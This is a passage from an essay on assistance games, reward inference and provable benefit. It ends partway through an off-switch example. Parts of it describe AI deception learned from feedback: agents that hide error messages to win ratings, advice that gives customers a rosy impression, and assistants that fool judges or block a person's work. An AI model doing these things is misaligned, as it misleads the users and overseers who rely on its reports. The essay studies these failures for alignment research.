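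Proving that a machine keeps to a standard doesn't by itself show that it benefits anyone. The machine would be provably beneficial if everyone affected accepted the standard because they correctly expected to be better off with the machine than without it. But this argument again depends on measuring benefit by people's own preferences. When real agreement is too hard to reach, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept. To find those standards, designers would still have to work out what people want.

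Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no theorem of this kind, and they say that current methods for training assistants on agreed norms lack a general theoretical framework. They claim that, in practice, people will agree more easily on rules for an assistant than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. This is plausible for a rule against lying to users. But people can agree on a bad rule, and they may find out only after the machine has followed it for some time.

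## Whether behaviour reveals what people want

Even if preferences are the right target, a machine still has to learn what they are, and under Russell's third principle it can learn them only from behaviour. Many reward functions would fit even the behaviour of someone who never made a mistake. Real people do make mistakes, so the machine also needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour.

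### Many rewards behind one walk to the kitchen

A person at her desk wants coffee. She walks into the corridor, where she can go on to the kitchen or turn back. The example ends when she enters the kitchen. Entering the kitchen is worth 10 to her, and the other steps are worth nothing. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step she waits. From the desk, the kitchen is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her, and she goes straight there.

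A robot that watches her could explain the walk by any of these reward functions:

| Step | Her reward | Shaped reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk to corridor | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Corridor to desk | 0 | −100 | 0 |

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. This set always includes the function that assigns zero to every step, because walking to the kitchen is then as good as any other route.

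The shaped reward seems to describe someone who loves the corridor and hates the kitchen. But the whole walk comes to 90 + 0.9 × (−90) = 9, as before, and a lap from the desk to the corridor and back comes to 90 + 0.9 × (−100) = 0, also as before. This is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Φ gives each place a number, called its potential. Here it is 100 for the corridor and 0 for the desk and the kitchen. She gains 0.9 × 100 on entering the corridor and loses 100 on leaving it a step later, so the two cancel out. Any other number would do as well as 100, so infinitely many reward functions fit the walk.

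This is often harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, sets out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of evidence the same, and which changes matter for each use of the reward. Shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so a robot that learned the shaped reward would still go to the kitchen, as long as it planned in the same office with the same discount factor.

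With a discount factor of 0.8, though, the robot would never fetch the coffee. By the shaped reward, going to the kitchen is worth 90 + 0.8 × (−90) = 18, while a lap between desk and corridor is worth 90 − 80 = 10 and pacing back and forth for ever is worth about 27.8. Changes to the environment can be just as damaging. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still give arbitrary values, in another environment, to any action whose consequences have different probabilities there. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as well as on the action and the starting point.

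### What a second situation adds

The robot can also use such changes to rule out explanations. Someone with her tastes but a discount factor of 0.8 would still go to the kitchen. The shaped reward predicts that this person would pace instead, so the robot could rule it out by watching them. It couldn't rule out a milder version with a potential of 20 for the corridor, because that version also favours the kitchen at 0.8, and a perfect planner's choices show only which option is best, not by how much.

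People who sometimes choose the worse option reveal more. Cao and colleagues study people who choose action a in situation s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, the sum runs over all the actions a′ available, and λ sets how random the choices are. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions on each, a reward function has 400 numbers. The frequencies of her actions supply only 300, because those on each square must add up to one. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each square, much like the potentials.

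Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations can fill this gap. If two people have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in environments that differ enough, their behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, which never affects a choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three people. But the observer has to know the discount factors and λ, and has to know that the people want exactly the same things before learning what those things are.

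An observer who can design the situations relies less on informative ones arising by chance. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm that recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible from a small, logarithmic number of experiments. The observer must be able to decide what every action leads to, which a programmer can do for a simulated agent but nobody can do for a person's life. The paper also covers the case in which the observer has to choose from a fixed list of environments.

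Comparisons, the usual evidence in RLHF, leave less room for doubt in principle. Suppose a rater prefers the better of two pieces of behaviour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in their rewards and β measures how reliable she is. If she prefers one 73% of the time, d is about 1/β, and if she prefers it 88% of the time, d is about 2/β. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons like these, including comparisons of single steps, determine the reward of every possible step. A rater who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the rewards. Her mistakes also reveal the sizes of the differences, but only because the theorem assumes an exact formula for how often she makes them.

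### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They explain behaviour by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and blind spots. The walk to the kitchen now has explanations such as these:

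- she wants coffee and always chooses the best action;
- she hates coffee and always chooses the worst action;
- she wants nothing, and her planner produces this walk whatever the reward.

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the competing explanations still predict the same behaviour. Using an earlier theorem, they add that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

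The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. If a pair explains her behaviour, running its planner on its reward generates that behaviour. A few more lines of code then turn the behaviour into the third explanation, with its indifferent planner and zero reward. If those lines take c bits, the indifferent explanation is at most c bits longer than the simplest one. A similar construction gives a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

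We can turn (p, R) into (−p, −R) by adding little more than two minus signs. Here −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its opposite. So if (p, R) is the true account of her, an account in which she wants the exact opposite is at most c bits longer.

These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short. They show that we cannot rely on simplicity to exclude the wrong pairs, but not that simplicity always favours them. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a gap of ten bits favours the shorter one by about a thousand to one, and the theorem doesn't establish which is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the indifferent one. They support this with examples such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits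 of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A true account of a shopper would have to include how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

To infer preferences despite the theorem, designers have to add assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Designers could assume, for example, that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy, which rules out the coffee-hater who always chooses badly. Observation can't confirm this assumption, because her behaviour fits both accounts equally well. But people constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this sort.

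Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help as well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Anyone who could read her decision procedure could see whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's confidence. But they would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

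Designers therefore can't leave the machine to learn the whole human model from behaviour alone. This doesn't refute assistance games, which start from a human model and so already contain a normative assumption.

### How much a wrong human model matters

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. If small errors in the model led only to small errors about what people want, designers could improve it step by step.

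Whether behaviour reveals what people want depends partly on the model of how they choose actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) finds that a model on which people always act optimally tolerates no error. If the robot only needs to know which behaviour is best, the Boltzmann-rational model, on which people choose better actions more often, tolerates a great deal of error. It works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the robot needs to rank all possible behaviour correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong estimate of how random people are. None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how much people discount future rewards or about what actions lead to.

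That analysis counted even a slight difference as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two reward functions, from 0 when they rank all behaviour the same way to 1 when they rank it in opposite ways. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, which they regard as a very large error. The same is true of errors about the effects of actions.

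The walk to the kitchen shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.89 but the robot believes it is 0.9. Her walk fits a shaped reward with a potential of 250 for the corridor, which gives 225 for entering the corridor, −240 for the kitchen and −250 for turning back. If the robot later learned her true discount factor but kept this reward, it would value the kitchen at 11.4 and endless pacing at 12.0, so it would choose pacing and she would not get her coffee.

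However, a sensible prior would make it very unlikely that someone gets a reward of 225 from entering a corridor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but designers would then have to make sure that they hadn't excluded the true one. They also prove that even a tiny change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Such a reversal does little harm when the person is almost indifferent, as when she chooses coffee over tea 50.1% of the time and a robot infers that she prefers tea.

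Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too prove a negative theorem. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, for any set of observations there could be a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as you like, but whose reward the robot would get badly wrong. But such a person is unlikely, because they would have to deviate at exactly the actions the robot happened to record.

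Their positive theorem assumes that the logarithm of the probability of each action curves downwards, by at least a fixed amount c, as the reward parameters θ vary. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If c is 2 and D is 0.01, the robot's estimate of θ will typically be within about 0.1 of the truth, and halving D halves the bound. The assumption roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments on grids and a game of landing a spacecraft, though, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward, whether the data came from simulated biases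 or from real players.

Skalse and Abate object to how this theorem measures error. Doubling every reward leaves behaviour unchanged but can move θ a long way, while two tiny rewards can be close together and lead to opposite behaviour. They also point out that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, but the data usually don't identify one. These are good reasons not to treat the bound as a safety guarantee. The experiments are still evidence that ordinary biases are less damaging than the worst case, at least in small tasks. Nobody has a value of c for real people making real decisions, which a proof of benefit would need.

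When a robot infers what people want from their behaviour, misjudging the kind of mistakes they make seems to matter more than how many they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know a simulated person's bias with robots that assume Boltzmann rationality, in random decision problems and a driving task. The wrong assumption made the robots' inferences far worse than the biases did. In one case, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. A robot that thinks she can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

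*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether people's biases can be learned from data, using simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness. A neural network learned to imitate how the simulated people planned, and the researchers used it to infer those people's rewards. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they either gave the network some tasks where the reward was known or started it off close to rational planning. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as finding that biases are difficult to learn without some prior knowledge of them.

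### Feedback from people who can't see everything

Raters can also go wrong because they see too little. Suppose an AI agent installs software successfully 60% of the time. The user sees only a log, and gives a rating of 1 if the installation seems to have worked and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that leaves the log alone gets an average rating of 0.6, while one that hides the error messages gets 1, because the user takes a clean log to mean success. RLHF would favour hiding the messages even if doing so cut the success rate to 50%.

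The opposite mistake can also do harm. Suppose another agent's installations always work, but it prints nothing, so she guesses that it has a one-half chance of success and gives it 0.5. If it printed a long report proving its success, the report would annoy her and lower the real value of its work from 1 to 0.8, but she would give it 0.8 instead of 0.5. Training would therefore teach it to print the report.

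Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an AI trained on ratings from a user who sees only part of its work. They prove that if training produces a policy that isn't truly the best, then compared with the best policy, it makes her overestimate its work more, sacrifices quality to make her underestimate it less, or does both. Designers can reduce the problem by modelling what she sees and what she believes about the rest. But if two outcomes always look the same to her, her ratings may never show which she would prefer.

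*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that in an assistance game, where a machine and a person share a goal, the machine can still have a reason to hide information from the person. One reason is to learn what the person prefers. Suppose a shopper always buys the cheaper of two coffees. An assistant could learn which she likes better by covering the prices and seeing which she picks. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference, or if she chooses with the assistant's need to learn in mind. The assistant may have another reason when a person makes random mistakes, since hiding some facts can lead that person to better choices.

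Delaying feedback can correct some of the errors evaluators make when they see too little. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise customers, for instance about what to buy. With ordinary RLHF, evaluators rated the advice straight away, and the models learned to give customers a rosy impression, which raised the ratings but served customers worse. Liang and colleagues then had evaluators rate the advice only after seeing a simulation of what happened when the customer took it. Models trained on this hindsight feedback served customers better in simulations and in tests with people.

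In the software example, the user would give her rating after trying the program, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding the errors. The method depends on the harm showing up in the simulation. A customer can mark the advice down if she discovers that her new television lacks a feature she asked for, but not if bad financial advice takes twenty years to hurt her and the simulation stops after a week. Hindsight doesn't reveal the planner either. If she regrets a purchase, the robot still has to decide whether she chose badly or has changed her mind.

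### What language models add

Language models learn so much about what people want from their training text that much of this might seem unnecessary. If a model is asked why a woman walked to the kitchen and made coffee, it will answer that she wanted coffee, not that she hates coffee and chooses actions that work against what she wants.

This repairs part of the problem. The text contains the shared assumptions about motives that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must be using, so designers needn't write them all down. But the designers are now assuming that people's descriptions of one another are broadly right, so this is not a counterexample to the theorem. That assumption is reasonable for everyday wants, and much better than assuming perfect rationality.

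Training text is a weaker guide where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their answers about their own values when the order of the questions changed. A model trained on this text can reproduce any of these judgments, but the text doesn't determine which one the model should use for a particular person. The text also contains little information about quantities that vary between people, such as how much inconvenience someone would accept to save money. The model still has to learn these from each person's behaviour or answers, which requires a human model.

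Understanding human values well doesn't protect a model from the effects of badly informed feedback. Such a model may predict more accurately which errors a user will overlook, and RLHF will reward it for using that knowledge if only the user's ratings count. To prove that the model is beneficial, designers would need a bound on how far its picture of human values departs from what each person wants, including in situations the training text never described.

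## Whether assistance games can be solved at realistic size

Even a machine with a perfect model of the human can have too much to calculate. This problem is separate from Nayebi's bounds, which concern how many messages agents need to exchange. In the office example, each player has one turn, and anyone can solve the game by hand. With more turns, the machine has to plan for everything the person might want and everything her later actions might reveal about it.

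### Why planning under uncertainty is hard

Suppose a robot has two possible actions and makes one of two possible observations after each. At each step, a ten-step plan needs an action for every sequence of observations the robot might have made so far. That comes to 1,023 choices, so there are 2¹⁰²³ different plans, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

A robot acting alone can plan backwards from the last step instead of comparing whole plans. It finds the best action for each belief it might hold by then, and uses the results to choose actions at each earlier step in turn. For ten steps it has to consider about 350,000 situations, which a computer can do in a moment. But the number roughly quadruples with every extra step, reaching about 4 × 10¹⁷ for 30 steps.

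Better algorithms can often skip much of this work, but probably not always. Planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm can solve such problems in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

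Planning is even harder when two players see different things. A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several players with a common reward, and each must act on its own observations. A player can't simply work backwards from its own beliefs, because its best action depends on what the other player will do after observations the first hasn't seen. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more players and a limited number of steps, which rules out a fast algorithm for certain. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), solving one may in practice take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

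### From two players to one planner

An assistance game is an unusually easy Dec-POMDP because θ is the only private information. To reduce the game to an ordinary POMDP, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them instructions. Since the coordinator doesn't know θ, the instructions to the person must include an action for every θ the person might have.

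Malik and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who are cooking together. She wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot doesn't know which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or does nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they make the right dish. The coordinator might tell her to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and tell the robot to prepare bread. In general, the number of possible instructions at each step is

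|A|^|Θ| × |B|

where |A| is the number of actions the person has, |B| the number the robot has, and |Θ| the number of things she might want. Here that is 4² × 4 = 64. With ten dishes it would be 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, and the coordinator would face that many options at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned about this much larger set of actions.

Malik and colleagues found that a planner can ignore most of these instructions. A planner that works backwards has already decided how the robot will respond to each thing the person might do. Because the person knows what she wants, the planner can calculate her best action for each dish without trying every possible list of instructions. It then only has to choose among the robot's four actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut never discards the best policy and makes each planning step faster by a factor of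 |A|^|Θ|, which is about a million with ten dishes.

In a version with two ingredients and three dishes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four dishes, while the new one solved the game with six in about 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed both methods much more than adding dishes did.

Under the best policies in these games, the person teaches the robot what she wants, sometimes in surprising ways. She starts with tomatoes if she wants soup, but if she wants a sandwich, she does nothing on her first turn, because any useful ingredient might make the robot think she wants soup. The robot infers that she would have reached for tomatoes if she had wanted soup, so it makes a sandwich. A robot that assumed she would act as if she were cooking alone sometimes made the wrong dish.

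The shortcut also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the planner knows how likely they are to take each action given its value. But it removes only the difficulty that the coordinator introduced. The remaining problem is still a POMDP, and Malik and colleagues say they are far from solving value alignment in the real world.

The reduction also requires that both players have exactly the same reward. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI coach for people learning to race drones. A learner wants to fly well now and is willing to rely on the coach, while the coach wants her to fly well later without help. Because their rewards differ, Wang and colleagues can't treat this as an assistance game, and the problem is as hard as games of hidden information in general. They build a model of the learner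 into the simulator, which turns the coach's problem into a POMDP, and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. They have no proof that the coach's policy is close to the best, but it was useful in a study with 33 people. Learners cut their lap times by 27.9% on average after 40 minutes of training, against 11.3% and 6.2% with two other coaching methods.

### An assistant that builds houses

Laidlaw and colleagues also gave up exact solutions and tackled a far larger assistance game. A person builds a house from a plan in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each of its 1,100 places holds one of ten types of block, including air. The plan is the θ of this game, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Earlier studies used assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. The person and the assistant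 each have over 20,000 actions, though only a few are possible at any moment. Placing or removing a block earns 1 if it brings the house closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the house further from it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first kept a simulated builder's behaviour fixed and looked for an assistant that worked well with it. They tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they have led to more reward, but the resulting assistant didn't help at all. They think the reward was too noisy, because it included points for blocks the builder placed, which the assistant hardly controlled, and because even a sensible guess about the plan was often wrong. Since most early attempts at building lost points, the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

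PPO did slightly better when the assistant was rewarded only for its own blocks and given extra encouragement to place correct ones. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. They adapted it from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero simulates sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, which requires knowing what each move leads to and how good the result is. But in Minecraft, the next state also depends on what the builder does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see.

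AssistanceZero therefore trains one network to make four kinds of estimate:

- which of the assistant's actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which type of block the plan has in each place;
- what the builder will do next.

The search simulates an action by the assistant, draws a likely response by the builder from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward as

Σ p(θ | h) r(s, a, b; θ)

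where h is everything the assistant has seen so far and the sum runs over every possible plan θ. No computer could add up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, but it doesn't have to, because the reward for a block depends only on what the plan has in that one place. The network needs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 places, or 11,000 numbers. If it gives a 70% chance that a certain place should hold a wooden block, putting one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40% it would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

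Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 attempts to build houses that it hadn't met in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The AssistanceZero assistant did just as well when it acted on the network's initial output without searching. Search had already improved the network during training, so the assistant's advantage over PPO didn't come merely from extra computation during the test.

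### From simulated builders to real ones

An assistant trained with an unrealistic model of a human builder might be of little use to real people, since a wrong human model can lead the assistant to wrong inferences. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builder. One, trained with PPO to build well on its own, finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated. The best of them completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%. A model that combined imitation with search predicted people's actions fairly well and built at about their speed.

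With this builder, the AssistanceZero assistant raised completion from 90.0% to 92.6% and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper, a method that corresponds to the first stage of training a chat assistant, saved the builder only about four actions.

Sixteen people then each built the same house four times after a practice round: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The assistant learned several behaviors in training without being instructed to do them. For example, when someone removed a block from a wall it had made too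 high, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that designers can train a useful assistant in a game much too large to solve exactly, but the conditions were favourable. The participants knew exactly what they wanted because they could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had roughly the right prior. The experiment also didn't include full RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge single actions, such as whether the assistant should have stepped left or up.

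Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and the hidden θ would be a written description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could read the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests the code must pass, some of which the user doesn't know about. As in other assistance games, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by deceiving the simulated user.

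The assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a judge as capable as the assistant, which should reduce the problem, but a capable model can still miss a well-hidden bug. The proposal would also need a simulated user who behaves like real users, and task descriptions that cover what real users want. Someone who asks for a business plan may care about many things that no one thought to include in the description.

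### A guarantee for repeated games

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (July 2026) give up some quality to get a proof. In their game, a person and an assistant interact over T rounds. Each round, the person learns her preference for that round and then takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The person's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each of her actions. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, the person has 5¹⁰ possible policies and the assistant has 5⁵, which gives 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. With 20 preferences and 10 actions each, there are 10³⁰ pairs, far too many to try one by one.

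Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe learning algorithms for both players that run fast and come with a guarantee:

(1 − 1/e) × best total − actual total ≤ a term of order T^(3/4)

The best total is what the players would have earned with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 63%. The formula leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. Because T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, so the players eventually earn at least about 63% of the best average reward.

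To see where 63% comes from, suppose the person's five actions earn no reward and serve only as signals. The assistant then needs five responses, one for each signal, that together suit as many preferences as possible. A simple method is to pick the response that suits the most preferences, then the one that suits the most of those remaining, and so on. If some set of five responses would suit every preference, then at each stage at least one of those five must suit a fifth or more of the remaining preferences. Each pick therefore leaves at most four-fifths of them, and five picks leave at most 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original total. With more signals, this limit rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, so the chosen responses always suit at least 63%.

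In the full game, actions can also earn reward, but an extra response still adds less when the assistant already has many others. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to find good policies without searching every pair. They first solve an easier problem in which the assistant can mix responses in any proportion, then convert the mixture into an ordinary policy.

They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which very few computer scientists believe. The proof relies on the signalling example, because Uriel Feige had shown in 1998 that beating 63% on that kind of covering problem is too hard. Their theorem is about the worst case, and an algorithm may do much better in most games. The theorem still resembles Russell's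 stronger theorem, which also allows for limited computing power.

The players in this game must also learn to cooperate without a common language. The person's algorithm calculates a plan for both players from all her past preferences and carries out her part. The assistant's algorithm tries different responses to each of her actions and favours those that earn the most reward. The two algorithms work together because the person rarely changes her plan and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. If the players agree on a code beforehand, she can signal each change with a series of actions, and the shortfall shrinks to order T^(1/2).

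### How much the 63% guarantee is worth

An algorithm that is fast in this technical sense may still take very long to learn. If each player has five actions and the full formula's unstated multiplier is set to one, the shortfall is guaranteed to be below 0.1 per round only after about 8 × 10¹⁵ rounds, or about 23 billion with the agreed code. These are upper limits, so the players might learn far sooner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

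The theorem also requires the person to follow the prescribed algorithm. She would have to remember every preference she has had, calculate the reward each pair of actions would have earned, and solve an optimisation problem before each move. The assistant can use any algorithm that adapts fast enough. But the theorem assumes that it learns the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant would have to infer it from the person's reaction, which may be misinformed.

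The person's preferences can change from round to round, but the guarantee fails unless the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so that preferences can't respond to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant earns a reward only by guessing the person's preference. With ten preferences and five signals, the best pair of policies would be right in at least five-sixths of the rounds. An opponent who chose each preference after studying the players' past moves could limit them to being right in half the rounds, which is less than the guaranteed 63% of five-sixths. The theorem doesn't cover recommendation systems, which influence what people want, though few people's preferences change in the way that is worst for their assistant.

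Even when all the assumptions hold, 63% of the best result may leave the person worse off than having no assistant. If she would earn 0.7 per round alone and 0.9 with the best possible help, the theorem guarantees only about 0.57. To prove the assistant beneficial in Russell's sense, designers would need to show separately that she never does worse with it than without it.

Each round is also independent, so what the players do now doesn't affect what they can do later. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to building a house block by block. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of longer tasks with a single lasting preference.

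### Goals a robot can learn in one move

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games that are easy to solve exactly, including some that last many steps. In their example, a person and a robot are making a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third block, and then the robot adds the last. In shape A, both new blocks go at the side. In shape B, one goes at the side and the other on top, in either order.

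Suppose she wants shape A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants B. She puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is building as if she were alone, it expects her to do this always if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. Its belief in A rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts its block on top and makes shape B. Putting her block on top instead would have made the robot even surer of B, so neither move gets her shape A.

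Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot predicts how the simpler robot would respond to each move, and which move a person who foresaw this would choose. Someone who wanted B would start on top, because a block at the side might suggest A. A block at the side must therefore mean A, so the robot completes the right shape whatever it believed at the start.

The calculation is very fast, taking time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting policies are the best possible if both players are perfectly rational and the game meets two conditions. Every goal must have at least one action that signals it and no other goal, and sending that signal must not reduce the person's reward. Their algorithm checks these conditions before it returns a solution.

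Many games fail the test. A game can't have more goals than the person has actions, which excludes the Minecraft game, with its 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. The office example also fails, because θ can take infinitely many values and a person who slightly prefers staples has to give up a little reward to teach the robot. The method also depends on the person thinking about the robot. Someone who wants shape B but starts at the side will get shape A, although the simpler robot would have built shape B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by calculation on the block example, not with people.

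### Between the proofs and the tests

AssistanceZero helped real people in tests, but no theorem guarantees how well it performs. Nobody knows how well the best possible assistant would do in the Minecraft game, so nobody can say how close AssistanceZero comes to it. The human expert's higher rating suggests there is room to improve. To prove a guarantee, researchers would need to bound how far the network falls short of the best assistant for its simulated builder, and how much less it helps a real person because she differs from that builder.

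The proofs have the opposite weakness, because they cover only games much smaller or simpler than most work people would want help with. In those games, Malik and colleagues can find the best policy exactly, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can guarantee a share of what that policy would achieve. Both results also hold only if the person behaves as the theorem assumes.

It is also unclear how far the success in Minecraft will carry over to larger goals. The assistant could handle 10⁴⁰⁰ plans because each block counts separately towards the score, so it never had to compare whole houses. Preferences about a life are harder to separate. How much someone would enjoy a job in another city may depend on whether her partner can find work there, and an assistant that scored the two separately could give her bad advice about both.

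## Whether an uncertain machine stays open to correction

Russell expects that a machine unsure what people want will let them switch it off. A theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supports this.

### The off-switch game

The office robot plans to clear out the supply cupboard. The plan is worth U to its owner, where U is positive if the robot saves her time and negative if it throws away things she needs. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

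- It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The robot's only objective is to make her payoff as high as possible.

Suppose the robot considers every value of U from −40 to 60 equally likely. The average is 10, so acting at once is better than switching off. If the robot waits, she will let it go ahead only when U is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and U then averages 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from her stopping harmful plans, which have a 40% chance of coming up and an average U of −20.

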